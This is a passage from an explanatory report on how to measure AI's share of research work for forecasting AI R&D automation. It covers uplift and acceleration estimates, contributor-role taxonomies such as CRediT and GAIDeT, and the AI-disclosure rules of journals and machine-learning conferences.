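# Measuring How Much AI Contributes to Research, and What It Says About R&amp;D Automation

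## What research automation means and why forecasters want contribution data

Research automation is the use of AI systems to carry out parts of research that people would otherwise do. It ranges from fixing a bug in an analysis script to taking a project from first hypothesis to finished paper. When the research is the development of AI itself, it is usually called AI R&D automation, and the companies that build the most capable models pursue it openly. OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that it had reached an interim goal, a "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

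Outsiders have few ways to check how far research automation has gone. One is to look at contributions, the parts of a piece of research that a person or an AI system carried out. If enough research came with a record of who did what, anyone could add up the records and track whether AI's share grows or stalls.

### The stages of a research project

In most research, someone chooses a question and an idea worth testing, designs an experiment, runs it, analyses the results and writes them up. The results usually suggest the next question. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes experiment design in AI development as largely writing and debugging code and assembling datasets. Running an experiment can be as simple as starting a program, or as hard as spreading a job over many machines and watching for signs of failure.

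*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the same work by job. Research scientists form hypotheses, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing time. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing and look for efficiency gains. Both read other people's work and communicate their own.

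AI has gone furthest with the engineers' tasks, but it has started on the scientists' tasks too. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes a project on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured how much of the gap a method closed between the weak supervisor's own score and the strong model's score after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

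Nearly all of that project's stages were automated, but a one-word label like "automated" wouldn't show who chose the problem, a stage where Anthropic still sees a large gap between Claude and skilled people. The stages also change. As AI takes over writing code, people may spend more time checking that experiments are sound, which is research work that hardly existed as a separate task before.

### Use, share, uplift and acceleration

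Four quantities tend to get mixed up in discussions of how much AI is doing.

*Use* is a yes-or-no measure of whether anyone working on a piece of research used AI for it. A scientist who asks a chatbot to polish an abstract counts as a user, and so does one who has AI do all the coding. At the leading companies, use is already so common that this measure can't rise much further, even if AI does much more of the work. Google, for example, reports some AI use in "almost all work that involves writing code or configuration", according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

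*Share* is the fraction of the work that AI carried out, and it can vary enormously with the unit used to measure work. By lines of code, Claude's share of what Anthropic merged into its codebase was above 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes a broader share, the fraction of AI R&D that AI itself performs. By that measure, Chan and Winter's paper says AI completed 1% of Anthropic's R&D work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. A company can therefore truthfully report 80% and 26% within a few months of each other. Share is also hard to measure when people and AI work together. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety group's chief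 scientist, points out that people spend a good deal of time gathering context so they can tell an AI what to do, and nobody has settled whether that counts as the person's work or the AI's.

*Uplift* is how much more a researcher gets done with AI than without it. It is hard to measure because people change what they do once AI makes some tasks faster. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives an example. A software engineer spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four code changes, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change, and the engineer, still dividing the day evenly, produces four documents and eight code changes. The old day's tasks would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. The new day's tasks would have taken twelve hours without AI instead of eight, an uplift of 50%. The gain in value lies between the two, and is 41%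 if value is the square root of documents times code changes. If AI instead cuts a five-hour code change to one hour, uplift is 67% on the old tasks and 200% on the new ones, and value rises 124%.

A person who estimates how long today's work would have taken without AI will usually overstate the gain, because today's work includes things nobody would have bothered with before, such as an interactive dashboard for a dataset. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median answers to three questions about the value of the work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. These are self-reports from a sample with low response rates, so the figures themselves deserve little trust. The gap between speed and value is more believable because METR had predicted it on theoretical grounds.

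*Acceleration* is how much faster AI capabilities improve than they did in an earlier period. Forecasters mostly care about this measure, but it is the furthest removed from anything a research team records. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started with one of Anthropic's figures and estimated most of the steps toward acceleration. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If coding had been half of a researcher's job and AI did nothing for the other half, uplift under a standard economic model would be the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Kwa took 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate because some of the extra code is probably padding or barely useful. Research also needs computing power, which faster coding does not supply, so under one plausible weighting, an uplift of 2.8 makes research only about 1.8 times as fast.

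Faster work by research staff speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor. Greenblatt estimates that about a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs and the rest from better methods, and that staff working four times as fast would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.75. He chose fourfold because Anthropic had polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent claimed roughly four times the output. His own low-confidence guess for the real labour speed-up at that time was about 1.55. The available figures for one half-year at Anthropic therefore range from an eightfold rise in code to an increase in the rate of progress that the company itself put "well short of" a doubling.

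### Why AI research is the special case

Unlike automating chemistry, automating AI research would produce better AI systems, which could then do more AI research. The idea dates back to at least 1964, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion", and that "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

Chan, Winter and their co-authors split the loop into two parts. AI systems that are good at research enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems. Earlier technologies had similar loops, since better chips run better chip-design software, but people still did most of the designing. As AI replaces people on more tasks, each improvement speeds up more of the process that produces the next one. A company can also put an improved model to work on research almost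 at once, whereas new chips need factories that take years to build.

Several things work against faster progress. Ideas get harder to find as researchers exhaust the easy ones. Experiments need computing power and data, some tasks may remain hard to automate for a long time, and a large training run can take three months or more whether a person or an AI planned it. Economists use a number called the returns to research effort, or *r*, to compare the extra progress from extra research labour with the rate at which new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below. Chan and Winter's paper relies on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. The uncertainty is wide, and the 90% range extends below 1 for two of the subfields.

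That argument applies only after full automation, so its practical importance depends on how close full automation is, and *r* doesn't help us estimate that.

Many writers call the whole process recursive self-improvement. METR (2026) stopped using the term in a technical sense because it found the meaning too loose. Some people apply it to any feedback from AI to AI development, which would mean it began years ago, while others reserve it for growth that no longer needs people. METR's economists instead ask whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration". They conclude that nobody can yet rule that out, and that the most uncertain part is how much the discovery of better algorithms speeds up as models become more capable.

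### What forecasters use now

Forecasters have mostly extrapolated from past trends. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) describes two popular ones. The first is growth in the computing power behind AI models, adjusted for better algorithms, which forecasters extend to the level where they expect an automated researcher. Nobody knows what that level is, so forecasters have to choose it by intuition. The second is growth in the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The widely read scenario *AI 2027* extended METR's version of this measure to predict when "superhuman coders" would arrive.

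Task length is a better measure, but the tests behind it use tasks that evaluators can easily set and score. Real research has vague goals, long waits for feedback and several projects competing for attention. Epoch AI calls extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure "streetlighting", and has drafted a list of the tasks in AI research as a partial remedy. The tests also have an upper limit. By spring 2026, METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, managed tasks of at least 16 hours, because METR's task set could not measure much beyond that.

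Records of who did what would be a different kind of evidence from benchmarks, because they come from real work. Their drawback is that they lag, since a model can pass a test on the day it is finished but has no record of contributions until people have trusted it with something. Toner and her co-authors still count such evidence among the most valuable to collect, and they suggest measuring the fraction of improvements for which an AI would deserve first authorship. Chan and Winter include "the fraction of research contributions produced by AI systems" among the data that governments could require companies to report, though for the most part no such requirement exists.

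### From the work to a conclusion

Any evidence of this sort depends on a chain of five steps. Suppose a coding agent (an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little human input) finds a way to make training cheaper. This work is the first step. Second, a person or a piece of software records that the agent, rather than the engineer who set the task, found it. Third, the team reports the record to people outside. Fourth, someone combines that report with many others. Fifth, a reader draws a conclusion from the total, for example that AI progress is about to speed up.

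Recording, reporting and adding up the data can each go wrong, and a later step rarely corrects an earlier error. Recording requires deciding what counts as one task, and METR's economists know of no standard way to divide work into tasks. Reporting depends on incentives, and Toner and colleagues describe what AI companies release as patchy: collecting the data takes effort, some of it is commercially sensitive, and a company looking for investors has reason to choose the flattering parts. Adding up requires a consistent denominator. Anthropic's figure for code per person divides by everyone who contributed any code in the previous twelve months. Kwa observes that the average would therefore fall if salespeople started writing a little code, even if no researcher had slowed down.

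Better data helps least with the last step, because people who agree on how much AI contributes can still disagree about what will follow. Suppose everyone agreed that AI now does 80% of the work in AI research. Some of the experts at the Georgetown workshop would expect AI to take over the remaining 20% soon, with progress speeding up throughout. Others would expect the gains from automation to fade, because each round of improvement yields less than the last. A third view applies Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science that the parts of a process nobody has sped up limit the whole. If AI did its 80% instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only five times as fast. A fourth view is that people will keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do.

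Reliability and validity, two terms from measurement theory, help in judging the earlier steps. A measure is reliable if the same work gets the same record no matter who records it or when. It is valid if the record tracks what it is meant to measure, which here is automation. Counts of lines of code are reliable, since two people who apply the same rule to the same codebase will get the same number, but they are a poor measure of how much research AI gets done. In a METR trial in early 2025, the ten developers who worked both with and without AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use it, so part of any rise in the count may be wordier code. Anthropic concedes that its eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, and OpenAI makes the same complaint about code counts in general, which are easy to gather but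 hard to interpret.

Asking researchers directly gets closer to the quantity that matters, but the answers are less reliable. METR worded two of its survey questions so that the answers should have roughly matched, but they differed noticeably. People can also answer the right question incorrectly. The developers in the 2025 trial believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower.

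## Contributor-role statements and how they could describe AI

Many journals already collect contributor-role statements, which usually appear at the end of a paper and list which author designed the study, which wrote the code and which drafted the text. For years most journals let authors word these statements as they liked. In 2014, 11 of the 15 multidisciplinary journals with the highest impact factors required some declaration of contributions, but only *Science*, *PLOS ONE* and *PeerJ* offered a standard template, according to figures in *Are research contributions assigned differently under the two contributorship classification systems* (2023).

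The best-known template is the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, or CRediT, a list of 14 kinds of contribution. Weaver's *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure (AID) Framework* traces it to a 2012 workshop hosted by Harvard University and the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity. Journals began to adopt it widely in 2015, and it became an American national standard in 2022. Hosseini, Kerridge and colleagues (2026) define the roles and give example tasks in *Enhancing, Understanding and Adoption of the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT)*, written for the committee that maintains the taxonomy.

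Conceptualization covers the ideas and goals of the research, and Methodology covers the design of the study. Investigation means running the experiments or collecting the evidence. Software is writing and testing code, Data curation is cleaning and documenting data, Formal analysis is applying statistics or other mathematics, and Visualization is making charts. Validation means checking that the results hold up. Writing is split into two roles, original draft and review and editing. The remaining four (Supervision, Project administration, Resources and Funding acquisition) keep a project running. The committee's example tasks mention AI only once, under Formal analysis, where a person applies "AI and machine learning models to predict outcomes".

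The standard also lets journals ask whether each person's part in a role was "lead", "equal" or "supporting", but doesn't require it, according to the reference article *Contributor Roles Taxonomy*. Each role has its own web address, so a program can find and count roles in papers' metadata.

Counting is harder in practice because most papers don't use CRediT. Hosseini and colleagues report that it was used in 22.5% (848,841) of the research articles, preprints and conference papers from 2024 with full text in Dimensions, a large database of publications. Rates are highest in engineering, biology, chemistry and medicine. Computing is not among these fields, and *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research* (2026) describes contribution statements as uncommon in two of its branches, data visualization and human-computer interaction. Coverage may therefore be low in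 computing, the field that forecasters care about most.

Many publishers also collect the roles only as a sentence at the end of the manuscript, so databases never receive them in structured form. Crossref, which registers most journal articles, announced plans in July 2024 to gather the roles centrally. Large datasets already exist, however. U-CHASS (2026), a research group at the University of Granada, has more than 1.5 million contribution records through an agreement with the publisher Elsevier.

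### How accurate the statements are for people

Before CRediT existed, researchers asked the corresponding authors of medical articles to declare their contributions to the same article twice. 69.7% changed at least one answer about their own work, and about a fifth changed their answer on whether they had helped draft the manuscript. In 69.4% of cases, the corresponding author and a co-author disagreed about what the co-author had done. A single differing tick on a long form counted as a difference, so the error rate for any one role is lower, but 10 or 20% per role is still large.

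The design of the form also affects what authors report. *Author contributions to ecological publications* describes a comparison of forms at the *Croatian Medical Journal* that looked for honorary authors, people on the byline who had not done enough to qualify. With a form that sorted contributions into categories, 63% of authors were classed as honorary, compared with 55% with an open-ended form and 19% with a checklist that made clear which contributions counted towards authorship. The most likely explanation is that authors tick what the journal seems to want.

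People also overstate their own contributions. Medical Xpress (2016) reports an experiment in which 699 business students estimated what percentage of their study group's work they had done. The estimates for each group consistently added up to more than 100%, and in groups of eight or more they passed 140%. Herz, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Authors overestimate their contribution to scientific work, demonstrating a strong bias*, argue that scientists do the same. Human co-authors can dispute one another's claims but an AI system can't, so its share of the work is probably the easiest for others to claim as their own.

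Random errors matter less for a trend than for a single paper. If authors misremember at the same rate every year, a steep rise in AI's contribution would still show up in the totals. But a new form, or a change in what authors think editors want to hear, could make the totals rise or fall even if AI's contribution stayed the same.

### What a role leaves out

A tick under Software shows that somebody worked on the code, but not whether the work took an afternoon or six months, or whether a coding agent wrote every line unsupervised.

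A February letter in *Nature*, *The Contributor Role Taxonomy tool must serve to record extent of authorship* (2026), addresses the first of these gaps. It asks for a record of how much each author did, in response to a 2025 article in which people central to CRediT's development argued for updating and extending the types of contribution. The letter is about human authors, but the same gap affects any attempt to use CRediT for AI. If a fifteenth role called "AI" were added, correcting one function and writing an entire codebase would be recorded in the same way.

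The extent of AI's contribution is hard to quantify, however. *Exploring Industry Practices and Perspectives on AI Attribution in Co-Creative Use Cases* (He and Do) reports interviews with 12 people who build AI products at a large company. One imagined working out all the connections in a document and having AI put them into words: "100% of the text is AI, but the thoughts are mine". Another had asked for a chart and then for several changes, and wondered whether that guidance counted as a contribution. Both the person and the AI make repeated edits, and the software often keeps no record of who made them.

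An AI's autonomy is separate from how much of the work it does. An agent might write all of a program from a detailed specification, or write half of it after deciding what the program should do. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) proposes five levels, from L0 to L4, based on who controls the workflow, who carries out the tasks and who has the authority to accept the results. At L2, AI does substantial parts of the research but people verify them. L3 is for systems that produce credible results without routine human checks at each step.

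CRediT's Validation role covers some of the checking, but it applies to the paper as a whole. In mathematics, *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) shows why that is too coarse. Suppose AI supplies a key lemma, a smaller result that a theorem depends on. If the authors check the lemma and its place in the argument, the lemma remains AI-assisted, but the complete proof can receive the grade A-1, for analytical verification. A proof written by people can't receive that grade if it relies on an AI lemma nobody has checked. Contributor statements therefore need separate entries for the origin of the work and the amount of checking.

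Some classifications combine how much a person contributes with how closely they check the AI's work. In its survey of computer scientists, *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) defined "high" human involvement as the author providing most of the contribution and closely verifying what AI produces, and "low" involvement as AI providing most of the contribution and the author checking it loosely. Neither label fits a team that lets an agent do nearly everything and then checks the result line by line.

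### Schemes made for AI

Weaver, a librarian then at the University of Waterloo, adapted CRediT for AI in 2024. Her AID Framework has 14 headings. The first lists the tools, their versions and the dates of use, and the others cover kinds of work such as Methodology, Execution and Data Analysis. Authors include only the headings they need and write a short description under each. In Weaver's sample statement, ChatGPT wrote the first draft of a survey and Microsoft Copilot verified themes in the answers. Colons and semicolons separate the parts of a statement so that a program can read them.

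The headings do not match CRediT's roles one-to-one. Code falls under Data Collection Method, which includes developing "software or instruments used in the study". No heading covers validation or drafting the manuscript from scratch. An author could describe either under another heading, but a program that counts headings would miss it.

*GAIDeT (Generative AI Delegation Taxonomy)*, by Suchikova, Tsybuliak and colleagues (2025), treats AI's work as a set of tasks that a person has delegated. In the CUNY Graduate Center's *AI Use Disclosure*, an online form based on the taxonomy, users state who delegated the tasks, which can be a person's name or just "Collective responsibility". They also give the tool and version and select the delegated tasks from a list. The form then generates a declaration to paste into the manuscript.

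GAIDeT is the closest thing so far to a working extension of CRediT for AI. Bioregistry's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Delegation Taxonomy* lists it as an extension of CRediT, with identifiers that software can read. In Leiden Madtrics' *GAIDeT*, its designers complain about vague disclosures such as "We used ChatGPT to improve clarity". Their own post discloses that they used ChatGPT-4 for "translation, proofreading, and editing", which is more specific about the tasks but doesn't tell a reader whether ChatGPT translated a paragraph or the whole post. The designers also acknowledge that the scheme cannot guarantee verification.

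IBM's AI Attribution Toolkit is the only one of these schemes with a direct question about how much AI contributed. According to IBM Research's *AI is changing how we work*, its three main questions are how much the person did relative to the AI, what the AI contributed, and who reviewed and approved the result. The answers become a short standard statement, like a Creative Commons licence. The first question is the most valuable to a forecaster, but answering it takes the kind of judgement that people get wrong. IBM's researchers surveyed 155 of the company's workers, who generally gave a person more credit than an AI for equivalent work.

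The International Science Council's *Towards a reporting standard for AI disclosure* (2025) finds other faults in IBM's toolkit. Each statement covers only one AI tool, and the way it describes the human part may not suit research by agents. The report prefers frameworks that combine set categories with free description, such as AID and GAIDeT. Weaver co-wrote the report, so this preference is not neutral, but the specific objections to IBM's toolkit are easy to check.

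A common standard may replace all three. In *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure*, Weaver, McNeice and colleagues (2026) propose 18 categories of research task, from idea generation to editing. They reject a numerical threshold for disclosure because they see no clear way to calculate what proportion of a study's results AI influenced. One category covers generating, refining and auditing code, so a paper in which AI wrote all the software would get the same label as one in which AI only checked the software for bugs. The consultation also covers whether authors should record which parts people checked, who checked them and what nobody could check. *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, Seghers and colleagues, 2026) schedules work on a draft "Vancouver Standard" from late 2026 into early 2027.

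| Scheme | What AI did | How much it did | How independently | Human checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRediT | No field | Optional degree, for people only | No field | Validation role for the whole paper |
| AID Framework | Headings with free text | Only if authors describe it | Only if authors describe it | No heading |
| GAIDeT | Tasks from a list | No field | No field | Name of whoever is responsible |
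| IBM toolkit | Types of contribution | Human work relative to AI | No main question | Who reviewed and approved |
| Draft global standard | 18 task categories | No number | No field | Still under consultation |

### Whether AI should have a role of its own

The argument for listing AI alongside people is mostly about accuracy. If a contribution statement can list only people, someone has to take credit for the agent's work or leave the role empty. *ClawXiv* (Kornai, 2026), a paper about a publishing system for joint work by people and AI, instead credits Claude Sonnet 4.6 in its contribution section with the economics, the governance framing and early discussions of a script in one revision from March 2026. Kornai accepts responsibility for every version but lists the AI systems as co-authors because he considers their intellectual contributions substantive.

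Few journals would print that byline, since publishers broadly agree that AI cannot be an author. They object that an author has to answer for the work, and an AI system can't respond to a complaint or correct the record. If a contributor list includes AI, readers might think the agent is responsible for the analysis.

Readers use contributor roles to judge authorship, although supporters of CRediT can reply that it was never meant to decide who is an author. Hosseini and colleagues repeat that point, and the taxonomy already covers "other contributors". *Beyond authorship* (2025) examined 91,626 papers in *PLOS ONE* for authors whose contributions did not meet the criteria. *Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences*, a review of surveys, put the share of honorary authors at 51% when researchers compared declared contributions with medical editors' criteria. An AI agent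 that had written the code, run the analysis and drafted the paper would have a longer list of roles than many of the people named as authors on such papers.

*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) proposes that authors state which categories of work involved AI and name the person responsible for verifying each AI contribution. They would also give the model's version, instructions and settings. This separates doing the work from being accountable for it, which seems better than leaving AI out or listing it as an author. A forecaster doesn't need the agent to be classed as a contributor rather than a tool, as long as the record shows what it did.

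### One paper recorded three ways

In a hypothetical machine-learning paper, researchers test whether removing near-duplicate documents makes a language model cheaper to train. Okafor has the idea and designs the comparison. Lind gives a coding agent the plan, and the agent writes the training code, runs 40 experiments, analyses the results and draws the charts. Rao writes the paper.

The agent works roughly as *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) recommends. It changes one variable per experiment, runs quick sanity checks before full benchmarks, and doesn't wait for permission between experiments. Lind reads its report from time to time and changes the priorities. At the end, Lind reruns five of the 40 experiments.

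Under plain CRediT, Okafor gets Conceptualization and Methodology, and Rao gets the original draft. Lind gets Validation, and probably also Software, Investigation, Formal analysis and Visualization, because those roles have to be credited to a person. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) includes a full grid of CRediT roles, with 11 authors down the side and the 14 roles across the top. A similar grid for the invented paper would have three rows and no place for the agent. A forecaster could learn from it how the people divided the work, but would overestimate how much of the programming Lind did.

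Under AID, the authors would name the agent and its version, then add four entries: Data Collection Method for the training code, Execution for the experiments, Data Analysis, and Visualization. With thousands of such statements, a forecaster could work out how often authors report using AI in each kind of work, and whether its use is spreading from analysis to conceptualization. The headings alone wouldn't show that the agent did nearly all of the coding, but careful descriptions under them might.

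In real papers, authors often aren't explicit about what AI did. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) sorted 159 AI-use statements from papers by the largest role each described for AI, and 24 of them described research work that AI did largely on its own. Even these tended to be less explicit than the statement the researchers wrote for their experiment. One phrase, "research ideation and execution", could describe almost anything. Another common wording, help with "writing this paper", might mean polishing the prose or producing the research behind it.

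The third record keeps the CRediT roles and adds an automation level to each, from 0 (no AI) to 5 (AI working autonomously). It also names the person responsible for each part.

| Role | Plain CRediT | AID heading | Role with level | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptualization | Okafor | None | 1 | Okafor |
| Methodology | Okafor | None | 1 | Okafor |
| Software | Lind | Data Collection Method | 4 | Lind |
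| Investigation | Lind | Execution | 4 | Lind |
| Formal analysis | Lind | Data Analysis | 4 | Lind |
| Visualization | Lind | Visualization | 4 | Lind |
| Validation | Lind | None | 0 | Lind |
| Original draft | Rao | None | 1 | Rao |

The 1s stand for small uses of AI, such as a literature question or a reworded sentence, that the authors left out of their AID statement. From many records like this one, but not from either of the other kinds, a forecaster could see the level for Software climb from 2 to 4 over a few years while Conceptualization stayed at 1. That would be evidence that AI was taking over the engineering but not the choice of questions.

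Turning the levels into AI's share of the work is much riskier. The plain average of the eight levels is 19 divided by 8, or about 2.4. Suppose that, without AI, Software would have taken 40% of the team's time, Investigation 20%, Formal analysis and the original draft 10% each, and the other four roles 5% each. Weighted by time, the average for the same paper is 3.2. Neither average is the percentage of the work that AI did. A level of 4 doesn't mean twice as much automation as a level of 2, so it is safer to track each role separately than to average the levels.

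The raters also need to share one scale. At Level 4 in *The Agentic Researcher*, a person still inspects the agent's report and redirects the agent, whereas L4 in *AutoResearch AI* is full autonomy. Two honest teams with identical workflows could enter different numbers if their journals used different scales. They might do so even on the same scale, because people often change their answers about their own work.

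The level for Validation also doesn't show how much checking Lind did. A 0 correctly shows that Lind did the checking without AI, but the level would be 0 whether Lind reran five experiments or all 40. Weaver, McNeice and their co-authors give examples of statements that would supply this information, including one in which a named author reruns every analysis and compares the results with the raw data. For the invented paper, the sentence "Lind reran 5 of the 40 experiments" would be enough.

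## What journals, conferences and preprint servers ask authors to disclose

The three researchers in the invented paper would probably have written down only what their journal or conference asked for. The main publishers and machine-learning conferences have rules on AI, but editors wrote most of them to protect trust in papers rather than to collect statistics. The rules therefore differ in what authors must disclose, where they disclose it and whether anyone outside the journal or conference can read it.

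### Why AI cannot be an author

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, rejected AI authorship in February 2023. COPE (2023) argues that an AI system can't take responsibility for the work and, because it has no legal standing, can't declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals*, updated in June 2026, adds that authors have to approve the final version and agree to its submission.

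Under Kornai's arrangement, a person answers for a paper that also lists AI co-authors. This partly meets the demand for accountability, but it doesn't meet the legal objection, because every listed author, including the AIs, has to declare conflicts of interest.

None of these reasons depends on how much the AI did. The 2026 rules of ICLR, one of the three leading machine-learning conferences, required a human author "for accountability" even if a large language model (LLM) produced an entire piece of research. An AI system would be missing from the byline whether it did 1% of the work or 99%, so any information about automation has to come from the disclosure.

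### What the journals ask for

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). In January 2026, ICMJE (2026) announced a new section on AI. In that section, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, ICMJE asks authors which tool they used and for what purpose, with no exemption for language editing. But the section refers to stages of "the editorial process", such as preparing, editing and reviewing a manuscript, so an author could reasonably wonder whether it covers an analysis an agent ran months before anyone started writing. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Technology*, an adaptation of ICMJE's recommendations, the publisher Longwoods asks for a description in both the submitted work and the cover letter, which readers never see.

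COPE's older statement is clearer about research. It covers data collection and analysis as well as text and images, but doesn't mention code. In it, COPE asks authors to explain in the Methods section how they used AI.

Elsevier asks authors to disclose AI use in two places. AI use in preparing the manuscript goes in a declaration just before the references, for which Elsevier supplies a template with blanks for the tool and the reason. AI use in the research, including any code written or edited with AI, goes in the Methods section. *Updated generative AI policies for journals* (Zhang, 2026) presents this as a distinction between preparing a paper and doing the research. The split makes sense for readers, but it makes AI use harder to count. A program can search for the declaration's standard title, but authors describe AI coding and analysis in their own words somewhere in the Methods.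 A count of Elsevier's declarations would therefore mostly measure AI's role in writing.

Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, makes AI use in research easier to find. Its *AI guidance for researchers, editors and reviewers* also has authors describe this use in the Methods, but they add an "AI Use Declaration" at the end of the paper that points readers there. A program could find papers that used AI in the research from the declarations alone. The publisher also asks for "the extent of AI contribution", which hardly any other publisher does, although it suggests no unit for measuring it.

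The same guidance sorts uses of AI into green, amber and red by their risk to scholarly judgement, which has little to do with how much work AI took over. Cleaning data and comparing possible methods are green, while extensive copy editing is amber. Someone measuring automation would probably give the first two more weight, since cleaning a dataset is research work and copy editing isn't.

Springer Nature forbids red uses, which include AI that has "replaced accountable human contribution" and the delegation of an author's responsibility to AI. If an agent took a project from hypothesis to conclusion without human intervention, the authors might have to admit to breaking the rules in order to describe it accurately. They could instead submit the paper elsewhere. Springer Nature's declarations would then understate the amount of highly automated research, even if every declaration were honest.

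*Science* once banned AI-written text. Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* reports that the journal's publisher reversed the ban in November 2023 and asked authors to note AI use in the cover letter and acknowledgments, with details in the Methods. According to Manusights' *Science Advances AI Policy*, a summary by a company that sells services to authors, the current rules depend on how AI was used. Authors disclose drafting and translation in the acknowledgments. They disclose data analysis in the Methods, along with writing or editing code "in a way that changes functionality". They don't need to mention polishing the language, searching the literature or tidying code.

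The functionality test sensibly excludes trivial help with code, but it could also exclude gains in software efficiency, which are a large part of AI development. If an agent rewrites a training program so that it runs twice as fast and produces the same output, the authors might decide that its functionality hasn't changed.

According to Manusights' *PLOS ONE AI Policy*, PLOS requires disclosure when AI generated or revised content or supported the research, but not when it only improved the language. The statement can go in a dedicated part of the Methods, in the acknowledgments or in a figure legend. Enago's *PLOS AI Guidelines* quotes the publisher's wording, which covers contributions "to a study" and so includes more than writing. *PLOS ONE* alone published about 18,300 papers in 2025, enough for a useful dataset, but collecting the statements would require searching all three places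 in each paper.

### What the machine-learning conferences ask for

Researchers in machine learning publish mostly at conferences, and the three best known, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, have chosen very different rules.

NeurIPS (2026) asks authors to describe their use of agents or LLMs only if it is "an important, original, or non-standard component of the approach". Its example is a paper about using an LLM to guide a search. Authors don't need to mention help with editing or "basic code assistance". The rule was designed for reproducibility and works well enough for that purpose. A reader who wants to repeat an experiment needs to know about an LLM inside the method but usually doesn't need to know who wrote the code.

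The rule may even mislead as a measure of automation, because the number of disclosures could fall as AI does more. Once every laboratory has agents write its experiment code, agents are standard, and authors have less reason to mention them. NeurIPS's 2025 version of the rule had nearly the same test for LLMs. The 2026 version extends it to agents but doesn't specify how much code an agent can write before its help is no longer "basic".

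NeurIPS has a stricter rule about writing for its position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting experiments. People must write the paper substantially themselves and use AI only for copy editing and similar changes, though AI may help with the research behind it. In 2026 the organisers decided to ask for evidence of "substantial human engagement" from 123 submissions, or 12.7% of the total. A forecaster can learn something from this figure about AI's role in writing position papers, but almost nothing about its role in the research.

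ICLR's disclosure rules come closest to what a forecaster would want. Every paper submitted to its 2027 conference (deadline 16 September 2026) needs a section on AI use, and the submission form collects some of the same information. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to disclose AI use in 12 kinds of task, including refining hypotheses, designing experiments, implementing methods and interpreting results. It recommends disclosure for another 16, from brainstorming to formatting references.

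ICLR's sample statement has authors list the required tasks they used AI for, those they didn't and those that don't apply. At most venues, if a paper doesn't mention AI, a reader can't tell whether the authors didn't use it, thought its use too minor to mention or forgot to disclose it. ICLR's format explicitly records where AI wasn't used, which makes it possible to calculate a proportion.

ICLR also makes more of its submissions public than other venues do. Under its author guidelines, all papers become public, including rejected and withdrawn ones, while NeurIPS lets authors choose whether to release rejected papers. If reviewers are more likely to reject papers that relied heavily on AI, a dataset of accepted papers will understate AI's role. ICLR's data avoids that problem.

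The lists are weakest on code, because "implement methods" is on the required list but "create or edit software code" is only on the recommended one. In machine learning, implementing a method nearly always means writing code, so two honest teams could read the lists differently. Neither list includes running experiments, and the only data analysis on the required list is qualitative and thematic. ICLR's 2026 rules were broader. They required authors to disclose any use of an LLM, and gave experiment code and the analysis of results as examples. If fewer authors report AI-written code in 2027 than in 2026, the rule change alone could explain the drop.

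ICML's 2026 LLM policy is about reviewing. ICML asks authors whether reviewers may use an LLM on their paper, and doesn't publish their answer in the proceedings. The policy includes no question about how authors used AI themselves.

Many machine-learning papers appear first on arXiv, a preprint server where authors post papers without waiting for peer review. arXiv asks authors to report significant use of text-generating AI the way their field reports other methods. Each field therefore decides what counts as significant, and arXiv has no separate disclosure form.

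| Body | What triggers disclosure | Language editing exempt? | Research tasks covered? | Where it goes | Format | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | AI use in preparing a paper | No | Unclear | Cover letter and paper | Free text | Only what is in the paper |
| COPE | AI in text, images or data work | No | Data collection and analysis | Methods | Free text | Yes |
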